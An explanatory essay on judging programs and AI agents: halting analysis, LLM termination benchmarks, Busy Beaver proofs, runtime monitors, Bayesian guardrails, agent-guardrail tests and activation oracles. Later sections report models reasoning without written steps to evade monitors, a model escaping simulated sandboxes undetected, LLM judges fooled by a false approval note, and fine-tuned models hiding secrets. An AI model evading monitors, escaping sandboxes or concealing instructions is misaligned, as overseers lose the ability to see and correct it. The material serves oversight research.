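An analyser that can answer "unknown" can avoid a false verdict even on the contrary program from the halting proof, which does the opposite of whatever the analyser predicts. Suppose this program stops when the verdict is "unknown". Either definite verdict would be wrong, so the analyser must return "unknown" to avoid a false one. The program then stops, which the analyser failed to predict, but its verdict wasn't false.

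### A quantity that keeps falling

An analyser can prove that a loop stops by finding a *ranking function*, a whole-number quantity that falls on every round of the loop and cannot be negative while the loop continues. If a clerk has 40 requests waiting, answers one per round and accepts no new ones, the number of waiting requests is a ranking function, and the loop ends after 40 rounds.

*Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder example. The program starts with any two integers, x and y. As long as x is above 0, it subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y. We can think of x as the clerk's backlog, and of y as the number of requests the clerk answers in a round minus the number that arrive. If y starts below 0, the backlog grows at first. Starting from x = 5 and y = −2, x takes the values 5, 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2 and −2, and then the loop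 stops.

The backlog is not a ranking function here, because it can rise. No formula of the form ax + by + c works either. In one round, such a formula falls by ay − b. If a is not 0, some value of y makes this amount zero or negative. If a is 0, b must be negative for the formula to fall, but then the formula drops below zero once y is large, even if x is still positive.

The proof uses two quantities in turn. While y is 0 or less, −y is at least 0 and falls by 1 each round, so this phase must end. After that, y is at least 1, so x falls by at least 1 each round until it is no longer positive. The loop therefore stops whatever the starting values. (The argument assumes that numbers can be as large as necessary. On a real computer, a number that grows too large may wrap round to a negative one, and tools usually check for this separately.)

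Every deterministic program that stops has a ranking function, since the number of rounds left falls with each round. But finding one is in general as hard as the halting problem. Analysers therefore search only for certain forms, such as linear formulas or short sequences of them, and return "unknown" if they find nothing.

### A state that comes back

One run that returns to an earlier state is enough to prove that a program can run for ever. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, include a small example in their instructions to language models. The example program stores one number, i, and runs until i is 0. Each round, it moves i two places towards zero, then reverses the sign if i still has the same sign as before.

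If i starts at 6, it becomes −4, then 2, then 0, and the program stops. If i starts at 5, it becomes −3, then 1, then −1, then 1 again. The program's only state is i, so i will alternate between 1 and −1 forever. The sequence 5, −3, 1, −1, 1 is a certificate of non-termination that anyone can check in four steps.

An endless run that never repeats a state needs a different proof, for example one based on an invariant.

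### Language models on 2,328 C programs

Sultan and colleagues asked language models whether each of 2,328 programs in the C programming language always stops. The programs came from the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), and about two thirds of them stop on every input. The models could answer that a program always stops, that it can run for ever, or that the answer was unknown.

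The competition's scoring penalizes wrong answers heavily. A correct "always stops" earns 2 points. A correct "can run for ever" earns 1 point with a valid certificate and nothing without one. "Unknown" earns nothing. A false "can run for ever" loses 16 points, and a false "always stops" loses 32. Guessing "always stops" therefore raises the expected score only if the guess is more than 94% likely to be right.

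Each model judged every program 20 times. Sultan and colleagues scored both single answers and a consensus method that drew ten of the 20 answers and returned "unknown" if their verdicts conflicted. The table compares the models with the competition's three leading tools. The highest possible score was 4,079.

| System | Single answer | Consensus of ten |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON (tool) | 3,685 | – |
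| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| UAutomizer (tool) | 3,334 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| AProVE (tool) | 2,219 | – |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

With consensus, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than every tool except PROTON. The weaker models gained the most from consensus, because it turned many of their wrong guesses into "unknown". The comparison between tools and models is not exact, because they had different amounts of computing power.

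The models were much worse at supplying evidence. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that a program can run for ever, only about 41% of their certificates were valid. Most of the rejected certificates had the right format but did not describe a valid endless run. GPT-5 also made more mistakes on programs that do several things at once. It failed on 15% of one such group and on almost none of the programs with simple loops.

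Models may struggle with certificates partly because they must write them as a graph of the program's states and steps. Sultan and colleagues also asked for a condition on the input, such as "i is odd". On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the exact condition 87% of the time and a correct graph 80% of the time. On 40 programs involving products and squares, it gave the exact condition 77% of the time.

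The scoring doesn't require a certificate for "always stops", so a language model can earn full marks for an unsupported answer. But proof matters most for this verdict, because nobody can run a program on every possible input. PROTON doesn't always supply a proof either. If it finds no endless loop, it relies on checks that give only high confidence that the program stops.

### A model that proposes and a program that checks

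Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In October 2026 Li and colleagues published RAINFALL, a system in which a language model suggests a ranking function and ordinary software checks it.

1. RAINFALL marks four places in the program where the model may add code that calculates the ranking function and states what must be true of it.
2. The model fills in the gaps.
3. A checker confirms that the model hasn't altered the original program. Otherwise the model could change a difficult loop into an easy one.
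4. The checker confirms that the added statements are complete and true. They must establish that the quantity falls every round, that it isn't negative while the loop continues, and that the loop ends once it is.
5. If a check fails, RAINFALL tells the model what went wrong and the model tries again. When its time or its number of attempts runs out, RAINFALL returns "unknown".

Using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved that 333 of 358 programs stop, 22 more than PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category of the 2026 competition. Together, the two systems proved that 346 stop. All 358 programs do stop, so the test didn't measure how well RAINFALL handles programs that run forever.

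A bad suggestion from the model only wastes time, as long as the checker works, as with the untrusted provers discussed earlier. The same approach could help show that a clerk never deletes a file. The model would suggest an invariant, and a checker would test it.

### Sorting all the five-state machines

Termination analysers have also settled every case in one large family of programs, the five-state machines. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Nobody knew whether this was the Busy Beaver value for five states, which is the most steps any such machine can take on a blank tape before stopping. The mathematician Allen Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that it was. When Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that nobody could contain a superintelligence, they cited the five-state case as an open problem.

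An online collaboration called bbchallenge settled the fifth Busy Beaver value in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. A five-state machine has about 16.7 trillion possible instruction tables, but many differ only in the names of their states or in instructions that the machine never reaches. After removing these duplicates, the collaboration had 181,385,789 machines to classify as halting or running forever.

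Each machine went through a series of *deciders*, programs that return "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown". The first decider simulated each machine for a limited time and looked for loops, including patterns that repeat further along the tape. It settled almost 97% of the machines. Most of the other deciders looked for a kind of invariant: a set of configurations that contains the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts.

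The deciders left 13 machines unsettled, so members of the collaboration proved one by one that these never stop. One of the 13 enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, far too many to simulate one at a time.

In spring 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released the whole argument as a proof in Coq, a system for writing proofs that a computer can check. The proof generates all the machines, runs the deciders and shows that the deciders are correct. To be convinced, a reader who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file, which states the result and defines its terms.

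The result gives a simple halting test for this family. Any five-state machine that is still running on a blank tape after 47,176,870 steps will run forever. This does not contradict the halting theorem, because the family is finite.

### Why some six-state machines resist

Some six-state machines appear to depend on hard problems about numbers. One of these, called Antihydra, carries out the following calculation:

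1. Start with the number 8 and a balance of 0.
2. If the number is even, add 2 to the balance and multiply the number by 3/2.
3. If the number x is odd, subtract 1 from the balance and replace x with (3x − 1)/2.
4. Stop if the balance would fall below zero. Otherwise repeat from step 2.

The numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, and after these eight the balance is 10. If later numbers were odd or even at random, like tosses of a fair coin, the balance would tend to rise, and given how far people have already followed the calculation, the chance that Antihydra ever stops would be less than one in 10²²⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the numbers aren't random, and nobody has proved that there is never a run of odd numbers long enough to stop the program. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if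 it is odd.

In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) used a system based on Google's Gemini models to study other six-state machines. The system found similar rules for 11 machines that nobody had analysed before, and proved in Lean that the rules exactly describe what the machines do. It is still unknown whether those 11 machines ever stop, so a complete and correct description of a program may not settle whether it halts.

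The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page listed 608 unsettled six-state machines as of 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. For seven states, the wiki lists 15,743,264. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the six-state value, although they know that the five-state value was proved despite Brady's prediction.

The standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle how some Turing machines behave. Yedidia and Aaronson built such a machine with 7,910 states, and researchers have since reduced it to 748 states, and possibly to 432. Aaronson conjectures that the axioms already fail to determine the Busy Beaver value for 20 states.

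### Are almost all programs easy to judge?

Hard programs may be so rare that an analyser will almost never be given one. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, prove that for one common type of Turing machine, a fast program can correctly decide whether the machine halts for a share of all n-state machines that approaches 100% as n grows.

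These machines start at the left end of their tape. If a machine tries to move left from the first square, it falls off the tape and the computation ends. Hamkins and Miasnikov count this as a failure to halt, because the machine never reaches its halting state.

If a machine's table is chosen at random and has a huge number of states, each of its early steps will probably lead to a state it hasn't visited before. The instruction for a new state is equally likely to move the machine left or right, so its early moves are like coin tosses. Half of such machines fall off at the first step, and about 92% within 100 steps. A theorem by George Pólya implies that this share approaches 100% as the number of steps grows. The checker only has to simulate an n-state machine for n steps and see whether it falls off.

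Almost none of these machines compute anything useful, so we can conclude very little from the theorem about software that people write. Hamkins and Miasnikov make a similar point about C++. Most random strings of text are not valid C++ programs, and if we counted the invalid ones as programs that do nothing, almost every "program" would be easy to judge.

The result also depends on the tape having a left end. If the tape is endless in both directions, the machine can't fall off, so the proof doesn't work. Hamkins and Miasnikov can then settle only about 13.5% of large machines, those whose tables contain no instruction to halt.

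For some programming languages, the opposite is true. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, study *optimal* languages, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. They prove that in such a language, no algorithm for the halting problem has an error rate that approaches zero as programs get longer. (A failure to answer counts as an error.)

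The reason is that the number of halting programs of up to n bits contains about n bits of information, so no description of it can be much shorter than that. Suppose an algorithm misjudged only one program in a thousand. Counting its "halts" verdicts would give almost the right number, and the correction would take about ten bits fewer to describe than the number itself. With a low enough error rate, this description of the number would be shorter than is possible. The theorem does not give a useful figure for the lowest possible error rate, but it shows that the share of hard programs depends on the language and on how we choose programs from it.

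### Programs chosen to be misjudged

An analyser's average accuracy matters less if someone is trying to deceive it. Suppose an office uses a language model to screen clerks, and the model wrongly approves one harmful clerk in 100. If a supplier writes 100 versions of a harmful clerk, and the errors are independent, the model has a 63% chance of approving at least one. With 300 versions, the chance is 95%. A supplier who can test versions on a copy of the model needs to submit only one that passes.

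Honest developers may cause the same problem by accident. If they keep rewriting a rejected clerk until the model approves it, they may remove the fault or only hide it from the model. A consensus of ten answers may not help much, because all ten come from the same model and may miss the same faults.

SV-COMP was not designed to measure how well tools and models judge programs written to mislead them. Its programs come from many contributors, and Sultan and colleagues describe them as closer to naturally occurring problems than to deliberate traps. They report that changing the names in programs didn't make models worse at a similar test, but they leave for future work any rewrites designed to mislead the models.

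An analyser that approves a program only after checking a proof doesn't have this weakness. A supplier can easily write a program that the analyser can't verify, but the analyser will then return "unknown" and the office can reject the program. To get a harmful clerk approved, the supplier would have to find a mistake in the checker or in the office's description of harm.

### A kernel written to be proved

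A cautious analyser rejects many good programs, but programmers can avoid this by writing programs that are easy to verify. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system *kernel* (the central program that controls a computer's memory and what other programs may do).

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 kernel do what its specification requires. The proof implies that every request to the kernel eventually finishes, so the kernel can't freeze in an endless loop. It also rules out several common programming errors, such as writing data outside the memory set aside for it.

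Klein and colleagues designed the kernel with the proof in mind. They kept it small and moved as many functions as possible into ordinary programs outside it. They limited the points at which one activity could interrupt another and avoided features of C that are hard to reason about. Even so, the proof took about 20 person-years, including work on general tools. It also assumed that the hardware, the start-up code, some low-level instructions and the *compiler*, which translates C into machine code, worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some types of processor.

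Unlike seL4's code, a trained neural network's individual weights were not chosen to make a proof easier, and there may be no precise specification of what the network should do. But a verified kernel can limit what an unverified program does. A later proof shows that seL4 enforces the access rights it is given, so an office could run an AI clerk on it without giving the clerk any right to change the files. If the proof's assumptions hold and no other program changes files on the clerk's behalf, the clerk can't delete the files, and nobody has to predict what it will try to do.

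## Can judging one action at a time replace judging the whole program?

An office can protect its files without predicting whether its clerk program will delete one. It can run the clerk under a *monitor*, a program that checks each action just before it happens and stops the clerk if the action breaks a rule. To prevent deletions, the monitor only has to recognise a delete command.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, compare monitors with guards, which approve or block a language model's output before anyone uses it. The output may itself be a program. If the model can produce every possible text, a guard that never errs exists exactly when some program can decide which texts break the rule. When no program can, every guard that blocks all the forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many harmless ones. A monitor that never errs needs only a program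 that decides whether the actions so far break the rule. This requirement is much weaker, and it is easy to meet for a rule against deletion. Amer and colleagues therefore prefer to control an agent's actions as they leave the system rather than judge in advance the text that requests them.

### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that observe a program's steps and can end the run. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can enforce only *safety properties*. A safety property is a rule that each run obeys or breaks regardless of other runs, and every violation occurs at a definite moment and cannot be repaired afterward. "Never delete a file" is a safety property because the first deletion breaks it, whatever the program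 does next.

A monitor cannot enforce the rule "answer every request." The clerk could always still answer later, so the monitor can never establish a violation. Stopping the clerk would only guarantee that the request stays unanswered.

Schneider gives a similar example about a shop. A monitor can enforce the rule that once a customer has paid, the seller does nothing except deliver, but it cannot enforce the rule that payment guarantees delivery, because the seller can stop before delivering. Similarly, a monitor could keep the clerk from starting a second request before it has answered the first, but the clerk could then stop responding.

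A deadline helps less here than it did with a halting oracle. If the clerk must reply within an hour, a violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent it, because stopping the clerk doesn't get a reply sent. A monitor that can also take actions itself could send a standard apology in the last minute, but the office would have to decide whether that counts as a reply.

Some monitors can also delay an action. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A monitor can enforce this rule if it can hold each payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate that must allow or block each payment immediately cannot enforce it, because the gate can't take back a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment would interfere with an agent that was about to confirm it.

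Even for deletion, the monitor must cover every way of doing the forbidden thing. Schneider's example is a two-state monitor that lets a program read files and send messages at first, but forbids sending once the program has read a file. This works only if the monitor recognises every operation that sends a message, including obscure ones deep in the system, and the program cannot alter the monitor.

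### When the violation comes too late

In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) add that the monitor must be able to decide in finite time whether a run has broken the rule so far. They show that the rules that meet all these conditions are exactly the Π₁ properties of programs, a level of the arithmetical hierarchy that includes "never deletes a file". A checker that must accept or reject a program before it runs can enforce only decidable properties.

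However, being Π₁ isn't always enough. Suppose two clerks take turns with a file. When one announces that it has finished, the office gives the file to the other and cannot take it back. The rule is that a clerk must never announce this if it will use the file again. To enforce the rule in time, the monitor would have to decide at the announcement whether the clerk will ever use the file again, which is as hard as the halting problem. If the monitor waits until the clerk uses the file again, the other clerk may already be working on it. Monitoring therefore works only if stopping the program when it breaks the rule still prevents the harm.

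Sometimes the office can change the program instead. Hamlen and colleagues describe a folder containing a secret file, where a program must behave exactly as it would if the file did not exist. No monitor can enforce this, because it would have to compare the actual run with one that never happened. But an administrator can rewrite the program so that every listing of the folder leaves out the secret file. The administrator doesn't need to know whether the program would have ignored the file, because one that would have behaves as before, and any other can no longer react to it.

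### Harms that no single action reveals

Secrets can leak through actions that are each harmless on their own. Suppose a clerk replies "busy" if a confidential contract exists and "free" if it doesn't. Neither reply breaks a rule, and anyone who sees only one run has no evidence of a leak. Detecting the leak requires comparing what the clerk does in the two cases, which is why Schneider excludes rules about information flow from those a monitor can enforce exactly.

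Other harms build up over several actions, and a monitor that keeps a record of earlier actions can catch some of them. For example, it can add up a clerk's payments and block any payment that would push the total over a daily limit. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate of this kind, written in Lean, for agents that change orders or issue refunds. The gate's decision on a refund may depend on the agent's earlier actions and the current state of the customer's account.

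The rulebook for such a gate can itself be hard to analyse. Ray proves that if rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no program can decide, for every rulebook, whether that rulebook would ever block an action. The question is decidable for a simpler class of rules whose counters only go up, and these rules can still enforce spending limits.

A monitor may also need to step in before any rule is broken. In an example from *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot starts cooking, then goes to fetch a parcel. If the monitor waits until the tenth minute and then switches the robot off, the stove stays on. To prevent the violation, the monitor has to estimate early enough whether the robot will be back in time. The office faces the same problem if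 the clerk's replies can cause another program to delete a file.

### A cautious estimate of risk

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail to block actions whose consequences are uncertain. The guardrail has a list of *theories*, each of which gives probabilities for what the system will observe and for the harm that a proposed action would cause. Each theory starts with a *prior*, its probability before any data arrive. The guardrail multiplies each prior by the probability that the theory gave to the actual observations, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Each rescaled product is that theory's *posterior*, its updated probability.

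The simplest risk estimate is the average of the theories' harm probabilities, weighted by each theory's posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If that member is in a minority, the average may be far too low. Trusting the most pessimistic member would be safe, but it would block almost every action, because almost any action looks dangerous under some far-fetched theory. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a theory that is pessimistic but still plausible.

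Their method for independent data, such as repeated tosses of the same coin, picks the theory with the largest value of

posterior × probability of harm

With enough data, the true theory almost certainly ends up with the highest posterior and keeps it. From then on, any other theory chosen by this comparison has a lower posterior than the true one, so it must have a higher probability of harm, and the chosen theory's estimate is never too low. But the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough. As with the guesses in the limit lemma, the estimate eventually becomes reliable, but the guardrail may have no way to detect when.

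An agent's data are rarely independent, because its earlier actions affect what it observes later, so the true theory may never become the most probable one. For example, if two theories disagree only about the first observation, no later data can separate them. But Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory's posterior is unlikely ever to fall very far. Suppose its prior is 0.2. Then 1/posterior starts at 5, and they show that it never rises on average. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 100, since otherwise someone could expect a profit from buying at 5 and selling at 100. So the chance that the posterior ever falls as low as 0.01 is at most 5%.

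The guardrail can therefore keep a set of plausible theories that probably includes the true one. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a small number α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory never leaves the set, with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest harm estimate in the set is then an upper limit on the true risk of every action at every time.

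### An example with three theories

Suppose the clerk wants to send a reply to an archiving program, and nobody knows how often such replies cause the archive to delete a file. The chance is 1% under one theory, 10% under another and 50% under a third. Their priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The office wants to be 95% sure of its limit, so δ is 0.05. It doesn't know which theory is true, so it uses the smallest prior, and α must be less than 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The office picks 0.009.

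The table shows what happens as the clerk sends replies and none of them causes a deletion.

| | No data | 3 replies | 10 replies | 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior of the 1% theory | 50% | 66.6% | 81.2% | 99.5% |
| Posterior of the 10% theory | 30% | 30.0% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
| Posterior of the 50% theory | 20% | 3.4% | 0.04% | almost 0 |
| Average risk | 13.5% | 5.4% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Estimate for independent data | 50% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
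| Highest risk in the plausible set | 50% | 50% | 10% | 1% |

If the office blocks any action with a risk above 8%, a guardrail that uses the average allows the fourth reply, but both cautious methods block it. If the 50% theory is true, three harmless replies in a row still happen one time in eight. In that case, the average and the estimate for independent data are both far too low, the latter because it already uses the 10% theory.

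Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker limit for dependent data that doesn't require working out the plausible set. This limit is the largest value of posterior × probability of harm, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. After three replies, with a prior of 0.2, it is 0.03 / 0.01, or 300%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100% anyway.

A guardrail that blocks every reply to the archive never gets the evidence that would lead it to allow one. The office would have to collect the 50 harmless replies another way, for instance in a sealed copy of the system.

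All these results require the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero. Suppose someone keeps tossing a fair coin, but the list contains only a theory that heads comes up 60% of the time and one that it comes up 40% of the time. The posterior then swings between the two forever.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine, or *bandit*, with ten arms. The agent knows each arm's ten features, which are each 0 or 1. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both its features and the hidden string have a 1, and each reward varies randomly around this average. Each of the 1,024 possible strings is a theory, and all have the same prior probability.

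The bandit explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, which Bengio and colleagues set at roughly the average reward they expected from the best arm. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, which are also the dangerous ones. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the bandit explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm.

They ran 10,000 episodes under each of several guardrails, all of which reject an arm if its estimated risk of explosion exceeds a limit C:

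- a guardrail that uses the average over all theories
- the method for independent data, although the data here are not independent
- the plausible-set method, with various values of α
- a "cheating" guardrail that knows the hidden string

The cheating guardrail had almost no deaths from explosions when C was small, but many when C was 0.1. Its risk estimates were correct, but a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion. A limit on the risk of single actions therefore has to depend on how many actions there will be.

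With α close to 0, the plausible-set method rejected almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward. The method for independent data was similarly cautious. With α close to 1, the plausible-set method seldom rejected an arm and deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased the reward up to a point, but when C was 0.1 and α was high, early explosions began to reduce it. For values of α in between, the plausible-set method performed much like the simple average, sometimes a little better or worse.

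This supports the method only modestly. The true theory was on the list by design, and the agent could calculate every posterior exactly, yet caution didn't clearly beat averaging. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the method also guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001, and the values that gave reasonable rewards were well above that. Above the threshold, the risk estimate was still too high more than half the time, but mainly for fairly safe arms. When an arm's true risk was 50% and α was large, the estimate was usually too low.

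### Was there harm, or only a record of it?

A guardrail learns about harm from records, and records can be wrong. Suppose the office logs every deletion. One theory is that "harm" means a file is gone, and another is that it means the log shows a deletion. As long as the log is accurate, both theories predict the same observations, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

Now the clerk proposes to switch off the log and clear the archive. Under the theory about the log, the risk of harm is close to zero, but under the theory about the files, harm is almost certain. If both theories are in the plausible set, the guardrail uses the higher estimate and blocks the action.

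This protection may end the first time the log fails. If a file disappears and the log doesn't show it, the data fit the theory about the log better, and the theory about the files may lose so much posterior probability that it drops out of the set. Bengio and colleagues show that if α is small enough, both theories will probably stay in the set until the log first fails. A guardrail could therefore try to prevent the first act of tampering, provided that tampering is also a harm under the theory about the files.

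They list six other open problems. A simple theory may fit all the data yet classify harmless actions as harmful, which could make the guardrail far too cautious. Exact posteriors take too much computation, and so does searching for a cautious theory before every action. A complete theory of the world would be too large to use, so the method would need to work with partial explanations. Someone must turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event that has a probability. Finally, a trained network that estimates the risk will make errors, and the agent may learn to exploit them.

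Unlimited computing power would make the calculations feasible, but it wouldn't settle how to define harm or correct the excessive caution. An office may also care less about the total risk than about how much an action adds to it, which is what the guardrail in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* estimates.

### Tests on language-model agents

Guardrails that predict risk now exist for agents built on language models, though they rely on simpler estimates than the cautious limits above. Wang and colleagues' system describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one situation followed another in recorded runs. For example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 steps, and it turned the stove on at 31 of them. The system uses these frequencies to calculate the chance that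 the rest of the run will be safe, and it steps in if this chance is too low.

In household tasks, asking the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept task completion at 80% of an unmonitored agent's. Halting the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. *DreamGuard* (2026) adds the option of holding an action, instead of allowing or blocking it, when the evidence is weak or risk has built up over earlier steps.

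Ray tested gates in which one language model judges another's actions while attackers try to misdirect the agent. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded in 949 runs. With a strict gate, 4 did, but the gate intervened on 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. A lighter gate intervened on 12% of calls and let 30 attacks through, but the drop from 45 could be due to chance.

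The strict gate also caused a few failures. In a comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. A blocked agent tries something else, so recordings of an agent without a gate can't fully show how well the gate will work. Ray also found that judges were easy to mislead. For 8 of 11 judges, adding a short false note that an administrator had approved the request raised the share of violations they missed by 20 to 60 percentage points.

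In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a gate that predicts the consequences of each action and blocks actions that look dangerous. The table compares the agents' scores, out of 100, on office-style digital tasks with and without the gate.

| Agent | Keeping to the rules, without → with gate | Completing tasks, without → with gate |
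|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 |

All four agents followed the rules better with the gate, although two of them completed noticeably less. The gate also made the models process about six times as much text. It was less useful in household tasks, where the share completed safely rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents. When Zhao and colleagues offered the predictions as optional advice, the effect on safety was small and sometimes negative.

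The predictions were least reliable for risks several steps ahead. Most steps are safe, so a model can have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the dangerous ones.

Better safety scores didn't always come from better predictions, because an agent that does very little breaks few rules. When Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's predictions with irrelevant text, its score for keeping to the rules rose by a further 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, the score for keeping to the rules reached 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7.

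In another test, the gate used a trial run instead of a prediction, trying each of Qwen's actions in a separate copy of the environment before allowing it. The score for keeping to the rules was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs. A trial run shows only an action's immediate effects, so the gate can still allow a series of actions that ends in harm.

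## Can a model trained to read another model's activations answer questions about it?

A guardrail checks what a clerk program does and writes. If the clerk is a language model, an inspector can also examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. An *activation oracle* is a second language model trained to answer questions about these numbers in plain language. It can sometimes reveal a secret that the first model never states, but many of its answers are vague or invented.

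### Reasoning without written steps

Many guardrails use one model to read another's actions and chain of thought. They become less useful if the model being read can do the important reasoning without writing it down. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that this is happening. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

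According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed six-minute problems at most. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

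AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Its attempts exclude the 64% of runs in which it refused to try.

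OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better pretraining can reason more without writing out the steps. OpenAI therefore expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve. Anyone who wants to know why a model did something may increasingly have to look at its activations.

### From a list of numbers to an answer

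Nobody can tell what a transformer's lists of numbers mean by looking at them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of the model to put them into words. An inspector could question a clerk in this way:

1. Run the clerk on a request and record its list of numbers for each token at one layer, usually about halfway through the model.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle, which is a *fine-tuned* (further trained) copy of the model the clerk is built on. The prompt contains the layer's number, one placeholder for each recorded list, and a question such as "Is the assistant planning to delete a file?"
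3. While the oracle processes the prompt, add each recorded list to the oracle's own numbers at the matching placeholder, just after its second layer.
4. Let the oracle finish processing the prompt and write its answer.

The addition in step 3 uses the formula

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where h is the oracle's own list at the placeholder, v is the recorded list, and ‖v‖ is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so that neither swamps the other. For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 10), their lengths are 5 and 10. The formula shrinks v to (0, 5), and h′ is (3, 9).

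An untrained copy makes little sense of the inserted numbers. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Questions about instructions.** The original model holds a conversation under a standing instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and answers questions like "What is the assistant's tone?"
- **Yes-or-no questions about a text.** These come from seven existing datasets and ask, for instance, whether a film review is positive or a statement is true.
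- **Missing words.** The oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and has to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after it. These make up about 600,000 of the examples, and nobody has to label them by hand.

The training is cheap. For a model with 8 billion parameters it took ten hours on a single GPU.

### Models with secrets

To test whether an oracle can discover something the inspector doesn't already know, researchers need a model with a secret and a record of that secret. Karvonen and colleagues used several models that others had fine-tuned for this purpose, and trained some of their own. The activations used to train the oracle came only from the original models, before fine-tuning gave them secrets.

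In one test, 20 models played the word game Taboo. Each had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The researchers asked each model for its word, which it didn't reveal, and recorded its activations. They then gave the activations to the oracle and asked it about the word. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of interpreting activations.

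Another model received hidden instructions in base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and followed them without mentioning them. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Anthropic notes in its summary of the work that an inspector could do better without looking inside the model. The most effective method was to begin a message with words like "The secret is" and let the model complete it.

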